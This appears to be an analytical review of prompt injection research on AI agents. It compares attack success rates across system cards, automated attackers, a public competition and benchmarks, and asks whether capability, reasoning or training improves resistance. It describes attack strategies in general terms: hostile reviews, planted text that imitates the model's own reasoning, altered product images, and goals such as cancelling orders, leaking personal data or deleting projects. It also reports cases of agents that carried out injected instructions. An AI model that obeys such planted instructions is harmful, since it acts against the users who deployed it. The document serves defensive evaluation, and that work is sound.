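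Gray Swan then ran a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, on the same 40 scenarios.

| Model, with extended thinking | Original Shade: successful attempts | Original Shade: scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: successful attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
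| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The fallback can't account for the result on Opus 5. Anthropic confirms that attacks succeeded against the model itself, though it doesn't say what share of requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in this run. If that share was no higher than the earlier 57%, attacks must have worked on roughly 79% or more of the requests that Opus 5 answered, even if every attack on Opus 4.8 worked. The low coding score in July therefore measured how well Opus 5 resisted one particular attacker and was a poor guide to how it would do against a better one.

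Fable 5.1 may be a real advance here. None of the 2,826 requests that it answered itself led to a successful attack, and every success went through Opus 4.8. The sample is much larger than 369, and the attacker was much stronger. But the comparison with Opus 5 isn't quite fair, because Fable 5.1 has a more sensitive cybersecurity classifier, which may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Users get the combined system, which failed more than half the time without further protection. Filters aimed at prompt injection reduced that to 12.80%.

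The September results for computer use and browsing are less dramatic. In 2,800 computer-use attempts, Shade succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes the difference to noise. The browsing test now has 110 environments, and attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 2.09% against Opus 5 and 0.28% against Sonnet 5. Classifiers send some of Fable 5.1's requests to other models, so of the 29 successes counted against it, 20 were against Opus 4.8 and one was against Opus 5. The other eight were against Fable 5.1 itself, a little under 1% of the attempts that it handled. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged all the scenarios low in severity.

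Fable 5 scored 6.04% in this version of the browsing test. Mythos 5, the same underlying model, had scored 29.7% in July. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 are very unlikely to have caused the drop, since Opus 4.8 had done even worse in July. The change in environments and attacks is a more likely cause, and it seems to have changed the score about as much as a new model generation would.

Anthropic has already replaced Fable 5.1. It announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new system card again has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz reviews along with the rest of the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

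### What other developers disclose

Almost all of the figures above come from Anthropic, including those for its competitors' models. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in early 2026 and found one developer, Anthropic, that published numbers on prompt injection. It also cited a test by the outside firm Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent measure of how much persistence helps an attacker.

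OpenAI has since published a score for indirect injection in its October results, which Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The score implies a failure rate of about 2.9%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. But the two tests use different attacks, so the similarity doesn't show whether OpenAI's models have improved. The overall percentage also doesn't give the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts, or separate coding from browsing.

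Google has published a comparison of its own older models. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on a large set of realistic injections generated by an automated attacker, and reported that attacks then succeeded less often without much loss in ordinary performance. In one email scenario, according to SecurityWeek, the success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The attack in that test was adaptive, meaning that it generated injections, tried them on the model and developed only the promising ones further.

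The adversarial robustness chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. Those results don't measure how often indirect prompt injection succeeds. The security firm PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one in which any attack has succeeded against another version, Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon may be very resistant, but PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its benchmark as the hardest.

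OpenAI's single figure and Google's older ones cannot be compared with Anthropic's, which cover several kinds of agent work and count both attempts and scenarios. Because Anthropic chose to publish this detail, including the 90.93% for Opus 5, its weaknesses are easier to see than its competitors'.

### Which way the tests are biased

Some features of these tests make a new model look better than it is. Developers choose which tests to run and when to replace them. Anthropic had good reason to drop a benchmark on which its models were close to a perfect score, but results from a replacement can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The 63% for Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts, the 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 and the 4.8% for Opus 5 in September come from three different sets of attacks, so they don't form a trend.

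A more serious problem is that the attacks were often made for older models. Gray Swan trained the original coding attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic developed the September browsing attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on later models. An attack usually works best on the model it was designed to beat. If the July browsing attacks were also developed against Opus 4.7, they were better suited to the next version, Opus 4.8, than to Opus 5, and this explains part of the fall from 31.5% to 3.70%.

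Anthropic recognises this effect in the Gray Swan benchmark, where models that competitors had attacked directly tend to score worse. The September card leaves those models out for this reason, but the coding test has no such correction.

A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of general behaviour, where 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and acting on it, up from 32% for Opus 5. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour. These percentages may not hold for injection tests, but a simulated inbox containing a suspicious message is fairly easy to recognise as a test.

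Other features of the tests make models look more vulnerable than they would be in use. Anthropic calls its assumptions about the attacker deliberately permissive. Shade develops its attacks on the same scenarios in which it is scored, and then gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker seldom knows the details of the target's set-up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that limits the attacker more. The attacker doesn't know the user's conversation, and the testers try each finished injection on many different conversations.

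The Gray Swan benchmark also contains only attacks that had already worked on several models, so its average attack is much stronger than an ordinary hostile email. The main results leave out protections that real products have. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the browsing test runs, always has injection filters on. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no browsing attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

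Test conditions that favor the attacker raise attack success rates for old and new models alike, so they mainly make models look more dangerous. Attacks made for older models raise the rates for those models more than for newer ones, so they exaggerate the improvement.

The comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 on the September benchmark largely avoids that second problem, because competitors had not attacked either model directly and both faced the same 1,804 attacks. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate, attacks would have succeeded in about 28 of Fable 5.1's runs, but they succeeded in five. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though Fable 5.1's more sensitive classifier may have contributed to it.

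## Are more capable models harder to hijack?

More capable models are slightly harder to hijack on average, but there are many exceptions. Newer models are usually both more capable and better trained against injection, so the falling hijacking rates in developers' own tests don't show which of the two is responsible. Comparisons of many models from different developers help to separate the two effects.

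Greater capability could plausibly make a model either harder or easier to hijack. A more capable model should be better at working out who wrote a piece of text and what the user wanted, so it is more likely to notice that an instruction in a marketing email didn't come from the user. But for the attack to succeed, an agent that falls for an injection must still carry out the attacker's task, which may take several steps in an unfamiliar program. A strong agent may complete those steps, whereas a weak one often fails partway through.

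### Agents that obeyed and then got stuck

Early studies found stronger models easier to hijack. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro had the most success against the most capable version of GPT-3 they tried. In 2024, the AgentDojo paper reported that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on copies of GitLab, a site for shared software projects, and of a Reddit-like forum. The attacker could only post issues and comments, as any user can, and had goals such as deleting the user's project or giving an outsider access to it. The paper reports how often each agent started following the injected instruction and how often it reached the attacker's goal. The last column of the table divides the second rate by the first.

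| Model | Started on the injected instruction | Reached the attacker's goal | Share of hijacked agents that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

*WASP* calls this "security by incompetence" in a later abstract. The reasoning model o1 was both the easiest to divert and the most likely to finish the attacker's task. Some of these comparisons are less clear because the models ran in different software, but o1 and GPT-4o-mini used the same kind of simple loop, and OpenAI had trained both to rank instructions by source.

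An agent's inability to complete an attack protects users only until the agent improves, and agents have improved a great deal since. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested recent models, such as GPT-6-Sol, as coding agents that control physical equipment. Indirect injections hidden in emails, vendor updates and the output of device drivers succeeded between 81.82% and 90.91% of the time. These rates match nine and ten successes out of 11, so the test was probably too small to rank the models. But it does show that current agents can complete an attack.

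### The 2026 competition

Developers have also trained newer models to resist injection, so old and new models no longer differ only in capability. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition to compare how 13 models from nine developers handled indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking the models in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tool calls, 15 coding and 8 computer use. They made about 272,000 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and stay hidden from the user.

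The organisers hid the models' names from competitors and asked developers to turn off their filters, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves. Attackers hijacked all 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the Claude and GPT models well below most of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 were both hijacked at least once in every scored scenario they faced.

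Uneven effort by attackers probably doesn't explain the ranking. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the models that faced more people did not have clearly higher rates. But the 50 most active competitors accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the exact percentages depend heavily on what a small group chose to try.

Dziemian (2026) points out in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the most capable models of its time. The organisers compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, an exam of very difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, on a scale where −1 would mean that success rates fell in a straight line as exam scores rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Exam scores therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates.

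The *p*-value was 0.3, which means that if capability and attack success were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. This doesn't show that they are unrelated, because with 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. The data are therefore consistent with greater capability strongly reducing attack success, having no effect or mildly increasing it. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would miss the usual significance threshold more than half the time.

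The 13 models amount to fewer than 13 independent data points, because models from the same developer share much of their training. Three came from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from Amazon. A science exam is also an indirect measure of the abilities that matter here, such as keeping track of where an instruction came from and operating software.

### Within a family and across families

Among the Claude models in the competition, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also both more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier. The pattern does not hold across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the exam, but the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for Kimi.

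Both results can be true. Models in one family usually get similar training against injection, so comparing them makes any benefit of capability easier to see. This training may differ so much between developers that the differences hide the effect of capability.

Dziemian concludes that training matters more than benchmark scores. The organisers saw large differences between model families that capability couldn't explain, and training is the most obvious remaining cause. The inference is reasonable, but the competition didn't measure training. The ordering of the Claude models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three models would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six.

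Later Claude models have not followed that order. In the July browsing test, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks far better than the more capable Mythos 5.

### What larger comparisons add

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the study of the earlier competition with 22 models, reports a similar result. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores on the same science exam, but some pairs of models didn't fit the trend. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities and very different resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in resistance. The competition included both direct and indirect injections, so its results are only partly about indirect injection.

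*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer jobs. The agent works at a command line in an isolated container on one of 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server. During the task, it encounters one of 56 attacks in a file, a configuration setting or a program's output. Across about 26,000 attacks with no added defence, agents acted on the injection 19.6% of the time on average, according to a judge model.

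The correlation with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, almost the same as in the 2026 competition and just as uncertain. The researchers' chart of this relationship leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models they tested. If the researchers also left them out of the correlation, it provides little evidence about the most capable models.

Those two models make a simple link between capability and resistance harder to believe. The judge counted GPT-5 as hijacked in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The judge counted an agent as hijacked once it acted on the injection at all, so Nano's low rate can't be explained only by a failure to finish injected tasks. According to the researchers, GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request, which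 it still completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. Following every instruction in a project's files makes an agent useful to its owner, but also to an attacker who plants instructions there.

INFUSE also shows that incompetence now offers much less protection against these attacks. Besides the judge, the researchers used a program to look for concrete signs of the attack, such as altered credentials. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the judge found that the agent had acted on the injection in 29.9% of runs, but the program found signs of the attack in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the two figures were 26.3% and 25.8%. The two methods don't always flag the same runs, but the figures suggest that the small model often started an attack without finishing it, while GPT-5 usually finished.

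The judge found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had acted on the injection in 3.2% of runs, the lowest rate in the study, while the program found signs of the attack in 11.4%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the low rate as resistance, because spending limits, which ranged from $1 to $3 per task, cut the model's runs short. An expensive model reaches such a limit sooner, so the limit can make a capable but expensive model look safer than it is.

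The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was fairly weak. Human annotators checked a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases and found that the agent had complied in 60 runs. The judge had missed 24 of them. However, judges from three developers ranked the models in much the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They took Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models trained specifically to resist injection, and compared each model with its original on the same 400 combinations of task and attack.

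| Model | Original | After training against injection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The larger model was more resistant than the smaller one only after the training. Capability may therefore help mainly by letting a model learn more from training against injection, which would fit the pattern among the Claude 4.5 models. Two pairs are not enough to establish that, but the training clearly helped in both. Even so, attackers in the public competition succeeded against the larger trained model, the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign, more often than against the Claude and GPT models.

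The strongest evidence that capability protects models from hijacking comes from *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), which compared 34 models. The researchers froze ten simulated applications at the moment when the model reads the attack and scored only its next response, so its ability to finish the job hardly mattered. The 210 attacks, which included both direct and indirect injections, were among the most effective of about 194,000 written by players of an online hacking game.

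More capable models were clearly more secure on this test, although the two that scored highest on an index of agent ability, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Model size alone made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that newer models are less likely to confuse the developer's instructions with outside text because they follow instructions more accurately. That may be right, but newer models have also had more training against injection, and the correlation can't show which of these made them more secure.

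This study may have found a clearer benefit than INFUSE did because of its design. Bazinska and colleagues scored a single response, so they measured whether a model recognises an attack and largely excluded its skill at completing a long one. INFUSE and *WASP* let the agent keep working, so greater skill could help the attacker.

Some weaknesses hardly depend on the model. In *LivePI* (2026), an attack placed in a group chat succeeded against every model tested. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the way the agent handles chat messages, which a more capable model wouldn't fix. The success rate of attacks in local documents varied more by model, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 50% for GLM-5.

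### Does more reasoning help?

Many models can reason at length before they act. Testers can switch this reasoning on or off without changing anything else about the model, so comparing the same model with and without it is a cleaner test of capability than comparing different models.

Bazinska and colleagues did this and found that reasoning made most models more secure. The exceptions were two very small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-Nano, which became less secure. In the earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and longer reasoning did almost nothing for o3-mini.

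Most models in the 2026 competition ran without reasoning, so it provides little evidence on whether reasoning makes models harder to hijack. When the organisers later reran successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% on the version without reasoning. Competitors had written some of these attacks against the thinking version, which makes its lower rate more impressive. But Moonshot released the two as separate models, so other differences in training may account for some of the gap.

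Reasoning models are not necessarily resistant to injection. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that injections diverted six leading models in 25% of tasks on average. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the highest rate at 43%.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking made the model easier to hijack in some kinds of work and harder in others.

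| Kind of work | Successful attempts, thinking off | Successful attempts, thinking on | Scenarios broken, thinking off | Scenarios broken, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17.44% | 7.03% | 38 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% | 9 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Browsing | 17.8% | 31.5% | 60 of 129 | 81 of 129 |

Thinking cut successful coding attacks by more than half but raised successful browsing attacks by more than three-quarters. It made no clear difference in computer use. Gray Swan's mistake with the thinking setting affected the newest models in its coding and computer-use tests, but the large difference in coding suggests that the setting worked for Opus 4.8.

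Anthropic does not explain the browsing result. It is unlikely to be chance, since a gap as wide as the one between 60 and 81 of 129 scenarios would arise by luck only about 1% of the time. The cause also can't be that a thinking agent explores more pages and so finds more of the attacks, because Anthropic chose environments in which the model always sees the attack.

INFUSE offers some evidence against the idea that thinking makes models easier to hijack by leading to longer runs, which give an injection more opportunities to take hold. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be easier to hijack, with a correlation of about 0.50. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared runs of the same model, the correlation was about zero. If the extra steps were the cause, a model's longer runs should have been hijacked more often than its shorter ones.

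Thinking might also help a hijacked agent finish the attacker's task, as greater capability seems to have done for o1. This would fit the browsing figures, but in coding, where finishing also takes skill, attacks succeeded less often with thinking on. Results for two newer models in the same browsing test don't fit this explanation either. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time with thinking on and 4.30% with it off. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 0.93% and 1.01%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The explanation could still be right, because these models may reject most attacks before their skill at finishing tasks matters.

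Reasoning may also give attackers something new to imitate. The most successful strategy in the 2026 competition was to plant text that looked like the model's own reasoning. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% across all strategies. But most of the competition's models had reasoning switched off, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a model easier to fool.

The explanation that fits best is that the browsing attacks happened to suit the thinking mode. Professional red-teamers wrote them, while the coding attacks came from Shade. If the red-teamers practised on a Claude model with thinking on, they would have kept the attacks that worked in that mode, and those would work less well with thinking off. Anthropic doesn't say which mode the red-teamers used. Testers could check this explanation by writing a new set of attacks against each mode and trying both sets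 on both modes.

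## Does resistance shown in one kind of test carry over to another?

Resistance carries over only partly. A model that stops nearly every attack in one test may fail often in another, and the ranking of two models can reverse between tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol score the same against direct attacks, but in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra.

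### OpenAI's direct and indirect scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection. In the direct test, a user tries to override instructions from the system or the developer. In the indirect test, third-party content contains planted instructions meant to lead an agent beyond what the user asked for. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The score is the share of attacks the model resists, averaged over all queries, so 100% minus the score is the attempt-level attack success rate.

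Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a matching 3.77% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect attacks, and a rate of about 0.05% on direct ones.

On October 7, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT and published new results in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, while Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%. Cross gives the same numbers for Sol but attributes the indirect score to a blog's analysis of the system card.

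Scores this close to 100% are easier to compare as failures.

| Model | Failures per 10,000 direct attacks | Failures per 10,000 indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 5 | 377 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1 | 287 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 420 |

The direct test has become too easy to show the difference in resistance between Astra and GPT-6 Sol, so their scores on it make them look equally resistant. OpenAI describes Astra's result on this test as saturated.

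The indirect scores are hard to compare over time. GPT-6 Luna failed 420 times, more than the 294 failures that TechRepublic's figures imply for GPT-5.6 Luna, although OpenAI wrote in September that GPT-6 Luna was substantially more resistant than its predecessor. The model or the attacks may have changed by October. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its tests change and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. These models are also no longer OpenAI's newest, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17.

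### Why planted instructions may be harder to refuse

A direct attack comes from a source with a known rank, so when the user's message conflicts with the developer's, the model can follow the higher-ranked one.

An indirect attack sits in material that the user asked the model to use, and the planted request may resemble the task. For example, a shopping agent is supposed to read reviews, and a review that recommends a product may be honest or dishonest. The attack may also appear only after dozens of steps, when the user's request is far back in the text the model is working from.

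These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI's scores can't confirm any of them. The two tests use different attacks in different settings, so part of the gap might come from GPT-Red being better at writing indirect attacks. To isolate the effect of the route, testers would have to send the same request to the same model by both routes.

### A test in which direct attacks worked better

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, found the opposite order. Their benchmark, StakeBench, uses a working copy of an online shop. The attacker can post product reviews with ratings and edit sellers' descriptions, as ordinary marketplace participants can. The attacker's goals include getting the agent to buy a particular product, cancel an order or reveal personal information.

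The researchers tested two browser agents, each with two models. NanoBrowser has separate parts for planning and navigation, while BrowserUse runs a single agent in a loop. Each indirect rate in the table comes from 468 runs and each direct rate from 324.

| Agent | Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 79.01% | 41.67% |
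| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.80% | 68.59% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 92.28% | 52.99% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.85% | 53.85% |

GPT-5 labeled which attacks had succeeded, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 91% of the time. Its errors are too few to explain gaps of 17 to 39 percentage points.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the two tests define "direct" differently. In OpenAI's test, the user is the attacker, and a higher-ranked instruction tells the model not to comply. In StakeBench, the attacker rewrites the user's request before the agent sees it, so the harmful instruction appears to come from the user, with the user's authority, and no genuine request remains for it to conflict with. Wang and colleagues include this condition only as a reference point and say that it deliberately gives the attacker stronger access.

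Direct attacks are not always easier to resist than indirect ones. A source's rank helps the model resist an attack only when the source ranks below the instructions it is trying to override. A customer trying to override a company's rules ranks below the company, but an attacker who can insert text into the user's message gets the user's rank.

StakeBench's direct attacks also have an advantage because the agent always reads them, while it may never reach a planted review. The models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the reasons for the gap should still apply.

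### Closeness and timing

Wang and colleagues tested two of the explanations for why indirect attacks succeed. First, they varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's. In every version, the user wanted to buy something, and the attacker planted text meant to redirect the agent.

| Attacker's goal | Succeeded on BrowserUse | Succeeded on NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a different product of the same kind | 70.83% | 79.17% |
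| Buy a product of another kind | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.56% | 27.78% |

The effect is large and would make any test with unrelated goals, such as AgentDojo's, a weak guide to how a model handles goals close to its task. However, the experiment used one type of attack in one shop and compared indirect attacks only with each other. It shows that closeness to the task matters, but not that it causes the gap in OpenAI's scores.

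Some failed attacks still harmed the user. When the attacker's goal was unrelated to buying, NanoBrowser failed to do the user's task properly in 48.61% of runs, far more often than it achieved the attacker's goal. A test that counted only successful attacks would miss most of those failures.

To test the effect of timing, the researchers started BrowserUse at four points on the way to the planted text. The attack succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent had to do the whole task from the shop's home page, and 97.2% of the time when it started at the planted text. After reading the records of the runs, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents that went wrong before they reached the attack, not to greater resistance among those that reached it.

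When the agent was certain to see the planted text, the success rate for this one goal was higher than any of the four averages for direct attacks. The comparison is rough because those averages also cover other goals, but much of the gap between direct and indirect attacks could be due to agents not always reaching the planted text.

Attacks succeeded more often when the model started further along in the run. Starting there made it more likely to reach the planted text but also gave it less history to process, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a long run makes a model more susceptible to injection. It shows only that any protective effect of a shorter history was smaller than the effect of reaching the attack more reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude that their rates should be read as a lower bound for a more capable agent, which would reach the planted text more often. That holds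 only if the newer agent is no better at resisting the text once it reaches it, and developers have been training agents to resist such text.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

The success rate of indirect attacks also varies widely with the kind of task. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in coding tasks. In computer use, where the agent works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

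Anthropic's July tests did not show coding to be safer than computer use, although these figures suggest it is. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, succeeded about equally often in both kinds of work against Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and it broke a larger share of the coding scenarios. If coding were inherently safer, the gap should still have appeared in July. Opus 4.8 also did worse in coding than the older Opus 4.6, most likely because it faced stronger attacks.

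Two other Claude models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, ranked in opposite order on two tests. On the July version of the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's browsing test, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

The browsing result is much stronger evidence than the Gray Swan result. About 383 attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 and 12 against Sonnet 5, a difference too large to be due to chance. The Gray Swan benchmark had fewer than 37 scenarios in July, so a single scenario in which attacks always succeeded within 15 attempts would add at least 2.7 points to the average. One or two scenarios could therefore account for Mythos 5's whole lead. In a September browsing test with different environments and attacks, Sonnet 5 again did far better than Fable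 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.

OpenAI's models show a similar reversal. In OpenAI's indirect injection test, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic. Luna, the cheapest of the three, looks slightly more resistant than the others. On the July version of the Gray Swan benchmark, the order was reversed, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. The differences in OpenAI's test are small and might be noise, but they did not indicate the large gap on the Gray Swan benchmark.

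Results can also differ between two tests from the same company. The security company NeuralTrust notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's older injection test for connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 on its older test for function calling, in which the model uses tools that a developer has defined. OpenAI has since dropped both tests because recent models do too well on them.

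### What changes from one test to the next

Tests of coding and browsing agents usually differ in the attacks, how those attacks are presented to the model, and the tools the agent has. Models may also have had more training for one kind of work than for another. Any of these differences could produce a gap in resistance, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Attack strength is the factor with the best-established effect. Opus 5 resisted the original Shade well in coding but failed against the stronger version on the same scenarios, so a better attacker can make as much difference as any switch from coding to computer use. This doesn't prove that stronger attacks caused Opus 4.6's gap between coding and computer use, but readers can't attribute that gap to the type of task without first comparing the attackers.

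A less certain cause is how the material reaches the model. A coding agent usually reads a file as text, which the software labels as the output of a tool. A computer-use agent may see the user's own window, a stranger's email and an advertisement in one screenshot, with no label on each part. Training a model to rank labelled sources might help less with screenshots. This is conjecture, because none of these tests put the same instruction into both a text file and a screenshot.

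Wang and colleagues showed that a picture alone can steer an agent. They added false promotional claims to the image of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi and left the rest of the page unchanged. The agents then chose that pack 76.67% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed ratings and the pack's was low, they chose it 23.33% of the time. The study was small, and the altered image was closer to false advertising than to a planted instruction. It also had no text version for comparison, so it can't show that images are more dangerous than words.

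The information around an injection can also affect whether it succeeds, though not for every model. The same researchers took a hostile review that tried to get an order cancelled and changed only its star rating. The attack succeeded against GPT-5 55.56% of the time when the rating matched the negative text, but only 19.44% of the time when the rating contradicted it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 86.11% of the time in both cases. GPT-5 apparently detected the mismatch, but a real attacker would choose the matching rating.

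StakeBench also gives direct evidence that the agent's software matters, because it ran the same attacks on the same shop with different software. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate of indirect attacks by 26.92 points on NanoBrowser but only 0.86 points on BrowserUse, so the size of GPT-5's advantage depended on the software.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower attack success rate on BrowserUse than on NanoBrowser may partly reflect erratic behavior. With Gemini, BrowserUse behaved erratically in 28.85% of attacked runs, for example by repeating the same steps, and the user's task went wrong in 45.30%. An agent stuck in a loop can't finish the attacker's task either, so the lower rate is weak evidence that BrowserUse made Gemini more resistant.

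The tools could also matter. The early web agents that obeyed and then got stuck suggest that an attack needing one command may be easier to complete than one needing a dozen clicks. This explanation is untested for the Claude results, and the Opus 4.6 results point against it, since that model was hijacked more often in computer use, where the agent works through screens and clicks.

### Does training carry over?

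Training against injection helps on unfamiliar attacks, as Meta's SecAlign models showed on the INFUSE tasks, but it may help less against attacks unlike those used in training. OpenAI trains its production models with GPT-Red and then tests them with GPT-Red's attacks, so a very high score partly reflects learned resistance to a familiar attacker. In OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak tests, an attacker not used in training wrote half of the prompts. The Astra card mentions no such precaution for the injection tests.

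The Gray Swan benchmark, which provides an outside check, uses 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. With OpenAI's safeguards switched on, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold improvement. In OpenAI's own indirect test, the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

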